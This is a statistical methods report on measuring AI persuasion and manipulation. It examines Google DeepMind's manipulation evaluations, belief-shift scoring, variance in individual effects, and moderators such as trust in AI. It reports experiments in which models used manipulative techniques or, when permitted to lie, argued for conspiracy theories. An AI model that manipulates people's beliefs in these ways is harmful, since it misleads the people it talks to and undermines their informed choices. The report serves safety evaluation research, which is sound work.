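| Finance, strengthened | 17% | 42%, 3.53 (2.71 to 4.61) | 49%, 4.76 (3.65 to 6.21) |
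| Finance, flipped | 35% | 62%, 3.05 (2.33 to 3.98) | 65%, 3.44 (2.63 to 4.51) |
| Health, strengthened | 58% | 50%, 0.73 (0.58 to 0.93) | 59%, 1.04 (0.82 to 1.32) |
| Health, flipped | 46% | 41%, 0.79 (0.62 to 1.02) | 55%, 1.42 (1.11 to 1.82) |

The AI outperformed the cards on both belief scores in policy and finance. In the policy experiments, 30.3% of the model's responses contained manipulative techniques with explicit steering and 8.8% without it, but neither belief score differed significantly between the two conditions.

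The AI also affected some behaviour. With explicit steering, the odds of signing a petition were 1.34 times as high as with the cards, and the odds of investing a bonus in the chosen funds were 1.52 times as high. The researchers found no significant effect on donations, on requests for professional advice or on either behaviour in the health experiments.

In health, the AI without explicit steering produced less strengthening than the slanted cards, though half of the people in that condition still met the standard for strengthening. Participants also rated the model as less knowledgeable and more repetitive in health than in the other domains. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety training may have made it stick closely to the information it had been given. The health cards may also have been unusually persuasive because they looked like reviews from a focus group, whereas the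 finance cards looked like analysts' opinions.

The cards strongly affect the comparison between domains. With explicit steering, the odds ratio for strengthening was by far the highest in finance, but the share of people who strengthened their beliefs was lowest there, at 49%, against 56% in policy and 59% in health. The finance ratio is high mainly because so few people strengthened their beliefs after seeing the finance cards. Without a group that saw no persuasive material, we can't tell how much either the cards or the AI changed beliefs in any domain.

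### Differences between India and the other countries

Indian participants differed significantly from UK or US participants in 22 of 24 comparisons, while UK and US participants differed from each other in only 5 of 12. In policy and health, Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less often than UK and US participants but were more likely to act, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

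These comparisons don't show that the AI had a different effect in India. Akbulut and colleagues combined the conditions before comparing countries, so the tests compare how often each outcome occurred overall and don't measure how much more often it occurred with the AI than with the cards. Indian participants might sign more petitions whatever they have just read. They might also start from different places on the scale, which would change how far they had to move. Researchers would need to compare the odds ratios between countries to find out whether the AI's effect differs. The current results are weak evidence about who is easier to manipulate, but they are a good reason to run the experiment in more than one country.

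### How far people have to move

The scoring rule requires very different shifts from people with different starting points. Suppose the AI argues for a policy. The last column shows how often people would meet the standard if nobody were persuaded and shifts were normal noise with a standard deviation of 10:

| First rating | Outcome | Points needed | Chance of meeting the standard through noise |
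|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Flip | 49 | Almost 0% |
| 49 | Flip | 2 | 42% |
| 50 | Strengthening | 25 | 0.6% |
| 90 | Strengthening | 5 | 31% |
| 100 | Strengthening | Impossible | – |

A move from 49 to 51 counts as a success, but a move from 2 to 50 doesn't. If the first rating is 50 instead of 49, the required shift rises from 2 points to 25. The rules also differ slightly between domains, since reaching exactly 50 counts as a flip in health but not in policy.

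Random assignment keeps the comparison between the AI and the cards fair, because both groups should have similar starting ratings and noise, but it doesn't do this for comparisons between domains or countries. If one country has more people at 49 and another has more at 2, the same conversation will produce more flips in the first.

Separating people by starting side has advantages. Changing an opponent's mind and making a supporter more extreme are different effects with different consequences, and an average over everyone can hide both. The split also prevents researchers from comparing supporters who have little room to move with opponents who have a lot. But researchers could keep these advantages by reporting the average shift on each side, without converting shifts to yes or no. The conversion hides how far people moved, and it puts supporters who turned against the policy in the same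 category as supporters who didn't change.

The missing information matters because Google DeepMind uses these scores in its safety decisions. Google DeepMind (2026) describes the evaluations as the foundation of its testing for harmful manipulation. It has defined a critical capability level, at which a model without extra safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. According to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), a model reaches this level for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably result in severe harm.

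An earlier test, with 610 people in the UK, found no significant difference in manipulative effect between Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) then reported a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for belief change, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and below the level that triggers an alert. But an odds ratio of 3.6 could mean that the share of people whose beliefs changed rose from 17% to 42% or from 50% to 78%, and in either case those people could have moved 2 points or 50. The ratio alone therefore can't establish whether a model changes beliefs "substantially". The maximum also depends on the test, since the highest ratio for Gemini 3 Pro in the larger study was 4.76.

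### Six people, two AI systems

Suppose two AI systems each argue for the same claim with a different group of six people. The two groups have identical first ratings and, for simplicity, the ratings have no noise or drift.

| First rating | Second rating with system A | Second rating with system B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 10 |
| 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 45 | 49 | 65 |
| 48 | 50 | 68 |
| 80 | 84 | 50 |
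| 95 | 95 | 100 |

These ratings give the following scores, using the policy rule for flips:

| Score | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean direction-aligned shift | 10 | 2.5 |
| Mean absolute shift | 10 | 12.5 |
| Mean share of room used | 15% | 23% |
| Total movement divided by total room | 20% | 5% |
| Moved toward the AI's side | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Flipped | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Strengthened | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

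System A is four times as persuasive as system B by the mean direction-aligned shift, but B scores higher on the mean absolute shift, the mean share of room used, flips and strengthening. B leads in absolute shift because of the person who fell from 80 to 50, since that measure counts driving a supporter away as persuasion. It leads in the share of room used because of the person who rose from 95 to 100, who used all of her room by moving only 5 points. Without her, A would lead by 18% to 7%.

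B's lead in flips reflects a real difference. A moved two firm opponents by 20 and 30 points, but they still disagreed, while B brought two nearly undecided people over to its side. B would probably have gained more support in a vote held the next day, though A may have done more to help a second conversation succeed. Under the health rule, A would also have one flip, from the person who moved 2 points to reach 50.

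### Matching the score to the question

Researchers should measure how far an AI moves opinion overall by taking the mean direction-aligned shift and subtracting the same score in a control group, or by the equivalent comparison of second ratings adjusted for first ratings. This is the best default because noise averages out and every point of movement counts. Reporting the result separately for people who started on each side shows whether the AI won over opponents or strengthened supporters' views.

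If the question is about a vote or another yes-or-no decision, researchers should compare the share of people on the AI's side at the end with the share in the control group. They should also report how many people crossed the midpoint of the scale in each direction and how many started within a few points of it.

If people start at very different distances from the AI's position and the question is how much of that distance they covered, dividing the group's total movement by the total distance it could have moved is safer than averaging the share each person covered. This score still assumes that the AI was arguing for the very end of the scale.

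None of these averages is enough to show whether an AI moves a few people a long way. To check for that, researchers should compare the treated and control groups' exceedance curves, which show, for each size of shift, the share of people whose direction-aligned shift was at least that large. The mean absolute shift is a poor substitute because a few large changes and many careless answers can both raise it.

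Researchers should choose the main score before they see the data, since the example shows how easily they could otherwise find one that favours either system. Publishing each person's two ratings, along with the side the AI argued for, lets others calculate the other scores.

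## Estimating how much people differ in their response

The most common error in this area is to treat variation in belief shifts as variation in the effect of the conversation, when noise also makes the shifts vary. Suppose a conversation moves everyone exactly 8 points toward the AI's side, and noise adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 15 points, roughly what the earlier assumptions about reliability imply. About 30% of people will then appear to move away from the AI's side, and about 2% will appear to move at least 40 points toward it. A researcher who took these shifts as true effects would wrongly report a backlash and a small group of very persuadable people.

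Exercise scientists often fail to account for random variation when they estimate how differently people respond to training. *Inter-Individual Heterogeneity in Aerobic Training Adaptations*, a review of this research, found only 15 studies that did.

Here are the three groups from the start of the report, all with an average effect of 8 points, after adding the same noise:

| Group | True effects | Standard deviation of shifts | Appear to move away | Appear to move 40 points or more |
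|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All 100 move 8 points | 15.0 | 30% | 2% |
| B | 20 move 40 points, 80 do not move | 21.9 | 40% | 10% |
| C | 60 move 20 points, 40 move back 10 | 21.0 | 35% | 5% |

Group B shows more apparent backlash than group C, even though nobody in group B really moved away and forty people in group C did. Group B also has twenty people who moved 40 points, but noise hides half of them.

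### Comparing the spread with and without persuasion

A control group shows how much shifts vary when nobody is persuaded. *A Statistical Framework to Interpret Individual Response to Intervention*, written for research on nutrition and exercise, explains that the control group's shifts contain measurement error and ordinary fluctuation, while the treated group's contain both of these plus any differences in the effect. This gives the formula

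standard deviation of effects = √(treated SD² − control SD²)

where SD is the standard deviation of the shifts. If it is 17 with the conversation and 15 without, the effects have a standard deviation of √(289 − 225), or 8 points. We have to subtract the squares because it is variances, not standard deviations, that add up when two influences are unrelated.

If the effects follow a bell curve with a mean and standard deviation of 8 points, the conversation pushed about 16% of people the wrong way and moved almost nobody by 40 points. But the mean and standard deviation would be the same if half the people moved 16 points and the rest did not move, or if 80% moved 4 points and 20% moved 24. The variance comparison can therefore separate group A from groups B and C, but it can hardly separate B from C.

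Some of the extra variance may not come from differences between people. *On the Relationship between Treatment Effect Heterogeneity and the Variability Ratio* (2020) distinguishes how much the average effect differs between people from how much the effect on one person varies between occasions. Because a language model writes a different conversation each time, the same person might move 15 points after one conversation and 2 after another. To separate the two sources, researchers need to observe each person in several conversations, for example on different issues.

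The estimate is also imprecise. *Different components of cognitive-behavioral therapy affect specific cognitive mechanisms* uses a formula for its uncertainty that, applied to the difference between the two variances, gives a standard error of

√(2 × (treated SD⁴/(*n*₁ − 1) + control SD⁴/(*n*₀ − 1)))

where *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of people in the two groups. With 100 people in each, the 95% interval for the standard deviation of effects in the example runs from 0 to about 13. With 500 in each, it runs from about 4 to 10. An experiment needs about 510 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting effects that vary with a standard deviation of 8, but only about 63 per group to detect an average effect of 8. If the effects vary with a standard deviation of 4, it needs more than 6,500 per group.

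Mills, Higgins and colleagues (*Detecting Heterogeneity of Intervention Effects*, 2021) also found in simulations that single trials have little chance of detecting such differences unless they are very large. They recommend pooling the difference in variance across trials. Persuasion researchers could do the same across issues if each issue has its own control group.

A result that isn't significant is therefore poor evidence that everyone responds alike. The review of aerobic training pooled estimates for systolic blood pressure and found an extra variance of 35 (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 71). The reviewers reasonably concluded that the evidence for individual differences was insufficient, but the interval allows a standard deviation of effects as high as 8 mmHg. *On the Relationship between Treatment Effect Heterogeneity and the Variability Ratio* argues that effects always differ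 between people in practice, so it is more useful to ask how much they differ than whether they do.

### When effects depend on what would have happened anyway

The formula assumes that the effect on a person is unrelated to how much their rating would have shifted without the conversation. Without that assumption, the relation is

treated variance = control variance + variance of effects + 2 × covariance

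where the covariance measures how far larger effects go with larger shifts in the absence of persuasion. Researchers can't observe it, just as they can't observe individual effects. If it is negative, real differences in the effect can leave the treated group no more varied than the control group, or even less varied.

Mills and colleagues give an example from a trial of online therapy for depression. After four months, depression scores had a standard deviation of 11.2 among people offered therapy and 13.5 among people on a waiting list, so using the formula would mean taking the square root of a negative number. Yet the original trial found that therapy helped severely depressed people more, which would bring the scores closer together. Adjusting for the scores at the start reduced the difference in variance from −62 to −21, as we would expect if this pattern explained much of the difference.

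Something similar could easily happen in a persuasion study. Suppose a model argues for a claim and moves everyone 20% of the way from their stable value to 100. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 and a reliability of 0.8, as before, the effects have a standard deviation of about 4.5. Second ratings have a standard deviation of 21 in the treated group and 25 in the control group, so comparing them again gives a negative estimate of the effects' variance. The shifts have standard deviations of 16.43 in the treated group and 15.81 in the control group, from which the formula correctly gives 4.5. Researchers should therefore compare the spread of shifts rather than the spread of second ratings.

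Even shifts can mislead if the effect depends on the first rating, including its noise. This might happen if researchers tell the model each person's rating and it argues harder with people who gave low ones. If the model moves people 20% of the distance from their first rating to 100, the effects have a standard deviation of 5, but the formula gives 8.7. The estimate is too high because people whose first ratings were low by chance would tend to give higher ratings the second time anyway, and they also get a larger effect. Researchers can avoid this by fitting a separate regression on the first rating in each group and comparing the variation that remains, which shows how much effects differ among people who gave the same first rating.

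Galanter, Carone and colleagues (2022) show in *Can the potential benefit of individualizing treatment be assessed using trial summary statistics alone?* that if we assume nothing about the covariance, we know only that the standard deviation of the effects lies between the difference of the two groups' standard deviations and their sum. For standard deviations of 17 and 15 points, the range is 2 to 32 points.

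Reaching 32 would require the conversation to reverse everyone's random movements, so that the people who would have drifted up most instead fell most. That is implausible when the movements come mostly from careless use of a slider. Values somewhat above or below 8 are much more plausible. Researchers can narrow the range by also using the average ratings and the ends of the scale, but usually not by much. If second ratings average 30 and 38 in the two groups, with standard deviations of 40, the upper limit falls only from 80 to 74.

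These limits matter to anyone worried about targeting, because a campaign that knew everyone's individual effect could talk only to the people it would move in the intended direction. If effects follow a bell curve with a mean and standard deviation of 8 points each, targeting this way would gain only 0.7 points per person over talking to everyone. With no assumption about the covariance, the gain could be up to 16.5 points under Galanter and colleagues' formula.

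Equal variances don't prove equal effects either. If both groups have a standard deviation of 15, the standard deviation of the individual effects could be anywhere from 0 to 30. Galanter and colleagues therefore reject several research groups' argument that similar variances leave little to gain from personalising depression treatment. *Does evidence support the high expectations placed in precision medicine?* reviewed 208 trials and found that the treated group's variance was on average 11% lower than the control group's. Treatments could produce this pattern by helping the worst-off patients most or by affecting everyone about equally.

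Unequal variances between the treated and control groups are stronger evidence that people respond differently, because adding the same number to everyone's rating can't change the spread. *Assumption-Lean Differential Variance Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection* (2025) uses this to test for varying effects, and notes that the test will miss differences that change the shape of the outcome distribution but not its variance. *Interindividual Variability in Functional Food Clinical Trials* treats extra variance only as a reason to look further, because dropout and the properties of the measure can also cause it.

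### How ceilings hide and imitate differences

The end of the rating scale can raise or lower the variance. Suppose everyone's underlying opinion is 85, each rating has noise with a standard deviation of 10, and a model arguing for the claim has effects that average 15 and vary with a standard deviation of 8. On a scale without limits, shifts would have a standard deviation of 16.2 in the treated group and 14.1 in the control group, and the formula would give 8. On a scale that stops at 100, the standard deviations are 12.0 in the treated group and 13.3 in the control group. The conversation pushes many people's ratings to 100, which hides both the noise and the differences between people, so the formula shows no variation in the effect.

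A ceiling can also make effects appear to vary when they don't. Suppose everyone's underlying opinion is 100, the top of the scale, and a model arguing against the claim lowers it by exactly 15. The scale cuts off upward noise in the control group's answers but records more of it in the treated group's, which have moved down. The shifts have a standard deviation of 11.1 in the treated group and 8.3 in the control group, so the formula gives a standard deviation of 7.4 for the effects, although the true figure is 0. Studies that recruit firm believers and argue against them are especially prone to this error. Researchers can reduce it by comparing variances among people who started far enough from the ends of the scale.

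One public dataset could support a comparison of this kind. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) randomly assigned conspiracy believers to discuss their theory with a model or to have an unrelated conversation, and the corrected data cover 2,094 people. Anyone who uses the data should use the September 2026 version, because Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the earlier file contained extraneous rows and that the paper and its code applied the screening rules differently. The researchers say their corrected results match the originals in direction, significance and substantive size. But those results are mainly about averages, and a few extraneous rows can change a variance much more than an average.

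### Reading an exceedance curve

An exceedance curve plots the share of people whose ratings shifted by at least a given amount, so it can show whether a few people's ratings moved a long way, which a standard deviation can't. If two groups have the same average shift but different curves, the curves must cross, because a group with more large shifts needs fewer or smaller shifts elsewhere to have the same average.

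The gap between the treated and control curves at a given number of points can differ from the share of people the conversation moved by that much. In group A, where the conversation moves everyone exactly 8 points, about 45% of treated people would appear to move at least 10 points, compared with 25% of controls. The gap is 20 percentage points, although the conversation moved nobody by 10. A better check is to shift the control curve to the right by the average effect. If everyone responded alike and no one was near the end of the scale, the shifted curve would match the treated curve. In group B, the shifted curve would predict that 2% of people move by 40 points or more, but 10% do. This check uses the whole distribution, so it can also reveal differences that leave the variance unchanged.

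### Large shifts in the conspiracy experiments

In experiments with people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues used exceedance curves to compare arguments for and against it. A language model checked that each person's description of the theory expressed real uncertainty, and the analysis included only people whose first rating was between 25 and 75. In the first study, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, which the researchers allowed to lie.

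The average changes were similar, with belief rising 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and falling 12.1 points when it argued against it. But 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Shifts of at least 10 or 20 points were more common when it argued for the theory. Costello and colleagues suggest that arguing for a theory convinced many people that it might have some merit, while arguing against it led a smaller number to abandon it more fully. They compared the sizes of the shifts only after seeing the data, although the difference in large shifts appeared again in a fourth study.

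In the second study, which used the standard GPT-4o, the researchers describe the two curves as comparable. Arguments for the theories raised belief by 11.9 points, and arguments against them lowered it by 12.9. In the third study, they told the model to use only accurate information. Arguments for the theories then raised belief by only 4.8 points, while arguments against them still lowered it by 11.2. Large rises in belief also became rarer.

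Without a control group, we can't apply the variance formula here, but we can compare the two arms. In the paper's first version, the 95% confidence intervals for the average shifts in the first study are 12.3 to 15.1 points for arguments in favour and 10.2 to 14.2 for arguments against. With about 546 people in each arm, these intervals imply that individual shifts had a standard deviation of about 17 points for arguments in favour and 24 for arguments against.

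If everyone had risen by exactly 13.6 points and all the remaining variation were noise, about 6% of people would have appeared to rise by 40 points or more. That is close to the observed 7%, so the large rises don't show that anyone was unusually persuadable. If everyone had fallen by exactly 12.1 points, the same noise would have produced large falls in only about 5% of people, far below the observed 16%. People therefore probably differed in how they responded to the arguments against their theory, unless the scale made large rises rarer.

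The same caution applies to individual cases. The paper's main illustration is a person whose belief that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99, then fell to 10 after a conversation correcting the false claims. With noise this large, about nine people in the same arm of the study would appear to rise by 50 points or more even if the true effect were 13.6 points for everyone. The person's messages, which went from hesitant agreement to calling on everyone to act, are better evidence of a real change.

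### Could room on the scale explain the gap?

Someone has to start at 60 or below to rise by 40 points, and at 40 or above to fall by 40. First ratings averaged 55, so more people had room to fall that far than to rise that far. The supplement plots the average shift against the first rating, and the main analysis adjusts for that rating, but neither shows how many large shifts the scale prevented.

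A rough calculation that does not appear in the paper can show how much this might matter. The standardised effects imply that first ratings had a standard deviation of about 11 points. If they followed a bell curve cut off at 25 and 75, about 65% of people could have risen by 40 points and 89% could have fallen by 40. Dividing each share of large shifts by the share of people with enough room gives:

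| AI's side | Moved 40 points or more | Had room to do so | Share among those with room |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the theory | 7% | 65% | 11% |
| Against the theory | 16% | 89% | 18% |

The gap shrinks from 9 percentage points to 7. If room left on the scale alone explained it, only about 39% of people could have started at 60 or below, which is unlikely with an average of 55.

But this considers only whether people have room to move 40 points, and not how close to the end of the scale they would have to go. Someone who starts at 55 has to reach 95, close to "definitely true", to rise by 40 points, but only 15 to fall by 40. People may be reluctant to go that close to certainty even when the scale allows it. Suppose each person moves some fraction of the distance to the end of the scale, and the larger fractions are all equally common. If 16% then fall by 40 points or more, about 9% will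 rise by as much, which is close to the observed 7%. This version has a weakness too, because it predicts a larger average fall than rise, and the study found a slightly larger rise.

Room on the scale therefore explains some of the gap and could explain most of it. Costello and colleagues are right to say that more research is needed on whether truth has a special advantage in producing large changes. Their data are public, so anyone could run a fairer test by matching people with equal room. For example, someone who started at 45 and heard arguments for a theory had 55 points of room, as did someone who started at 55 and heard arguments against one. If large falls are still more common than large rises across such pairs, room on the scale doesn't explain that difference.

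### Two kinds of people or one group cut in half?

Some researchers look for distinct types of people instead of measuring the spread of responses. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* introduces PersuasionTrace, a system that collects a new rating from people after each of the AI's messages. In one part of the study, 84 people discussed whether social media are making people stupid. The researchers sorted them into two groups by how their ratings changed during the conversation. In one group, 44 people barely moved, ending an average of about 4 points closer to the AI's side. The other 40 people moved about 44 points on average, mostly early in the conversation, and then moved partway back.

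The analysis used k-means clustering, which requires the researcher to choose the number of groups. For two groups, the method starts with two central paths and assigns each person to the nearer one. It then moves each central path to the average of its group and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. This produces two groups whether or not the data contain a natural division, just as a class can always be divided into tall and short pupils.

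A single bell curve could produce almost the same group averages as the observed 4 and 44 points. The 84 people moved about 23 points on average. If their final shifts followed one bell curve with that mean and a standard deviation of 25, splitting it in the middwould give two halves averaging 3 and 43 points. The researchers grouped people by their whole paths, not just their final shifts, but they acknowledge that overall movement largely determined the groups and that they need more data to distinguish subtler patterns.

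They also found that people in the high-shift group had higher first ratings and heard more emotional appeals. This doesn't show that the groups are real, because anything correlated with larger shifts would also be more common in the upper half of a single bell curve. The first ratings may matter partly because the AI argued against everyone who started above 50, and people who started higher had more room to lower their ratings.

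A histogram of final shifts with two distinct peaks would be better evidence of two groups. A single peak wouldn't rule them out, because two equally large bell curves with the same spread merge into one peak unless their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. Researchers can also simulate people from a single group, with the same average path and the same correlations between successive ratings as the real data, and run the clustering on them. If the simulated groups separate as cleanly as the real ones, the clustering isn't evidence of two types.

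Even a clear division between people who move a lot and people who move little might reflect differences between conversations rather than between people. To find out, researchers would need to have the same people discuss several issues, with the AI's side chosen at random and similar room for opinions to move on the scale each time. If those who move a lot on one issue usually do so on the others, persuadability is probably a lasting trait. If people switch groups from one issue to the next, the division depends more on the arguments they happened to hear or what they already thought about each issue.

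## Finding which people are moved more

Researchers can measure how widely effects vary without knowing whose beliefs will move most. To predict that, they need to find moderators, which are characteristics, such as age or trust in AI, that are associated with larger or smaller effects. Anyone who wanted to protect or exploit the most persuadable people would have to know these characteristics in advance. Finding them takes a much larger sample than estimating an average effect, and searching through many characteristics often turns up differences that are due to chance.

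### Testing one characteristic

The usual test adds an interaction term to the regression for the average effect. To find out whether people who trust AI are easier to persuade, a researcher could fit:

second rating = *a* + *b* × treated + *c* × (first rating) + *d* × trusting + *e* × treated × trusting + error

Here "treated" is 1 for people who had the persuasive conversation and 0 for controls, and "trusting" is 1 for people who trust AI and 0 for everyone else. The effect is *b* among people who don't trust AI and *b* + *e* among people who do, so *e* is the difference between the two effects. The coefficient *d* allows for the possibility that trusting people give different second ratings even without persuasion. Google DeepMind's comparisons between countries couldn't isolate *e*, because they combined the AI and card conditions.

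Detecting an interaction half the size of the average effect takes about 16 times as many people as detecting the average effect itself. Suppose half of the sample trusts AI, and we compare the effect in that half with the effect in the other. Each half's estimate has twice the variance of the overall estimate because it comes from half as many people. Subtracting one estimate from the other adds their variances, so the difference has four times the variance of the overall estimate, or twice the standard error. Since the difference is also half as large as the average effect, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter as big. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so making up that factor of 4 takes 4², or 16, times as many people.

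With the standard deviations used in the last section (17 points for treated people and 15 for controls), a study needs about 63 people per group to detect an average effect of 8 points. If the effect is 10 points among people who trust AI and 6 among the rest, detecting that difference takes about 1,000 people per group when half the sample trusts AI, and almost 1,600 when only a fifth does.

Small studies also exaggerate the differences they find. With 63 people per group, the estimated difference has to be at least 11 points to be significant, nearly three times the true difference of 4 points.

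### An effect in one group is not a difference between groups

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that helps people write a story about their own lives under a possible policy future. One comparison group read an expert-written story on the same issue. Another used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

Their first experiment, with 1,007 people, was about science funding. Among the 488 people who rated their familiarity with the issue at 1 or 2 out of 7, the system raised support for funding by a statistically significant 0.21 standard deviations compared with unrelated writing. Among the 519 more familiar people, the effect was close to zero. The difference between the groups could easily be chance, so it doesn't establish that the system works better on people who know little about the issue. The 0.21 has a standard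 error of about 0.11, and the other group's estimate is probably about as uncertain, which makes the difference about 0.2 with a standard error of about 0.15. Compared with the expert's story, the effect among unfamiliar people was 0.32, and the same rough calculation gives a difference between the groups of about twice its standard error.

The second experiment, with 894 people, was about protecting satellites from cyberattacks. This time the system outperformed both the expert's story and unrelated writing in both groups, on policy attitudes and on how close the risk felt to people's own lives. The estimated effects were always larger in the unfamiliar group, but the planned tests detected a difference between the groups only in the comparisons with unrelated writing. The lack of a significant difference in the comparisons with the expert's story doesn't show that the effects were equal.

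| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The conversation works on unfamiliar people | An effect within that group that differs from zero |
| It works better on unfamiliar people | A difference between the two groups' effects that differs from zero |
| It works about equally well on both | A confidence interval for that difference that excludes any difference large enough to matter |

### Searching many characteristics at once

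If a researcher tests 12 unrelated characteristics, none of which matters, there is a 46% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. With 20 characteristics, the chance is 64%. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, so 12 tests would each need a p-value below about 0.004. A less strict approach limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. Both corrections make real differences harder to detect, which raises the required sample size again.

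Testing characteristics one at a time can also miss combinations, such as an effect that is large only among older people who rarely use AI. A causal forest searches for such patterns automatically. It resembles ordinary machine-learning methods that predict an outcome, but it predicts how much the treatment changes the outcome. A careful analysis has these steps:

1. Split the participants at random into a training set and a held-out set.
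2. Take a random part of the training set and grow a tree. The algorithm tries many ways of cutting the sample in two, such as at age 50, and chooses the cut that makes the effects on the two sides most different. It then cuts each side again, and stops before the groups become too small.
3. Estimate the effect in each final group using people who played no part in choosing the cuts.
4. Repeat this for hundreds or thousands of trees and combine them, which gives a predicted effect for any set of characteristics.
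5. Rank the held-out people by predicted effect, divide them into quarters and compare treated people with controls in each quarter.

The last step matters because a forest's predictions vary at least a little even when everyone responds alike. If the predictions run from 5 to 15 points but the measured effect is about 10 in every held-out quarter, the predictions don't help identify who is more persuadable. If the measured effect rises from the quarter with the lowest predictions to the quarter with the highest, the ranking is informative, though it doesn't show which characteristics cause the difference.

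Ashkinaze and colleagues also used causal forests, and their results show why correcting for multiple tests matters. People who scored higher on personal distress seemed to respond less in the science-funding experiment (p = 0.018) and more in the satellite experiment (p = 0.012), although the comparison groups differed. A researcher who had run only one of these experiments could have found a plausible explanation for its result, but neither result survived correction. Only the result for familiarity did. In both experiments, greater familiarity was associated with a smaller effect on how close the risk felt.

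### Trust in AI and other candidates

Costello and colleagues pooled all four of their experiments with people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and fitted a causal forest to the conversations in which the model argued for its assigned side. There was no control group, so they compared people who heard arguments for their theory with people who heard arguments against it. This comparison measures a swing, the rise in belief in one arm plus the fall in the other. The estimated swing was 17.5 points for the quarter of people who were hardest to move and 39.1 for the easiest quarter, or roughly 9 to 20 points in each direction. A test for systematic differences was significant (p < 0.001).

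Much of this range could come from differences between the AI models rather than between people. The average swing was about 16 points in the third study, where the model had to be accurate, and 25 to 26 in the first two. In the fourth, it was between 39 and 41 for Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. Leaving out conversations in which the model didn't argue its side would raise the third study's average to about 19. That study supplied about a fifth of the participants and those three models about a quarter, so a forest that sorted people only by study and model would produce nearly the same range. The forest's inputs included the study, the model and each person's conspiracy theory. The swing also differed by theory, and was 38.7 points for the idea that 9/11 was an inside job and 18.3 for a cover-up at Area 51.

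The swing was 5.4 points larger for each additional standard deviation of trust in AI, measured within each study. It was 4.2 points smaller for frequent AI users and 1.6 points smaller for more educated people, presumably also per standard deviation. The evidence for the education result is weak (p = 0.042) because the researchers examined about ten characteristics. Political identification, conservatism, religiosity, race and age showed no reliable link with the swing. Women moved more than men when the AI argued against a theory, but not detectably more when it argued for one.

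Trust and frequent use had opposite associations with the swing, although people who trust AI probably use it more. Regular users may have seen AI make mistakes and learned when to doubt it. If so, the most persuadable people would be those who trust AI but haven't used it much. But nobody randomly assigned trust or experience, so other differences between these people could also explain the result.

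Lin and colleagues fitted causal forests to their Canadian and Polish election experiments, in which the gap in candidate preference between the two arms averaged about 10 points. They trained each forest on one part of the sample and estimated effects for the rest. In Canada, trust in AI was the most important of 19 characteristics, and effects were larger among people who trusted AI more. In Poland, age was the most important characteristic, and effects were smaller among older people.

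A characteristic is "important" here if the forest often used it to divide people, especially in its early cuts. One characteristic has to rank first even if none of them matters, so the ranking isn't a significance test. The Canadian forest also used only the 766 people who had the standard version of the conversation, and some of them were in the held-out set. The Canadian result for trust agrees with the conspiracy experiments and the Polish result for age does not, so the Canadian result is more convincing.

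Other studies found no link with trust. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), neither trust in AI nor experience with it predicted whether people reversed a moral judgment. People were more likely to reverse a judgment if they had low confidence in it or found it difficult. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), a role-playing exercise made people harder to persuade, but neither AI literacy nor trust in AI predicted persuasion.

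These findings don't necessarily conflict with the forest results. Halving the 5.4-point rise in the swing gives about 2.7 points in each direction. If shifts have a standard deviation of 22, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.12, and detecting it reliably takes more than 500 people.

Researchers also have to measure trust before the conversation, because the conversation can raise it. In the first conspiracy study, trust in AI rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale after the model argued for a theory, and by slightly less after it argued against one.

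### Do personality traits predict movement?

A trait can predict how far people move without making tailored messages useful, and tailoring can work even if the trait doesn't predict overall movement. Here are some invented effects for four kinds of people and two messages:

| People | Effect of message A | Effect of message B |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 12 | 12 |
| Wary | 4 | 4 |
| Extraverted | 12 | 4 |
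| Introverted | 4 | 12 |

A persuader gains by talking to trusting people instead of wary ones, but the choice of message makes no difference for either group. Extraverts and introverts are equally persuadable on average, but giving each group the message that works better on it raises the average effect from 8 points to 12.

The evidence on whether traits predict movement is inconsistent. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) found that a conversation with an AI could make people more willing to accept that their beliefs might be wrong. None of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) significantly changed the effect. More conscientious people showed larger increases in humility (p = 0.004), but that coefficient, which corresponds to *d* in the regression above, is for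 treated people and controls together, so it doesn't show that the conversation worked better on conscientious people. The outcome was also a general attitude to one's own beliefs, so the result may not carry over to persuasion about a particular claim.

*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) found that opinions changed more among people who were more agreeable, more extraverted, more trusting of language models, or higher in need for cognition (how much a person enjoys effortful thinking). A list of predictors can't support the title's claim that LLMs persuade "only" susceptible people. Predicting who changes their opinion is also easier than predicting whom the AI affects, because some people's answers are less stable than others' even without a conversation.

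Another study found the opposite for need for cognition. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people questions about science, logic and probability, then had an advisor argue for a right or wrong answer. People with a high need for cognition were the best at resisting persuasion. The tasks may explain the disagreement, because someone who enjoys thinking can check a claim about probability, but on a social issue they may just engage more with the AI's arguments. Jones and colleagues also gave their questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion after the conversations, which could have influenced the answers.

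### Do tailored messages work better?

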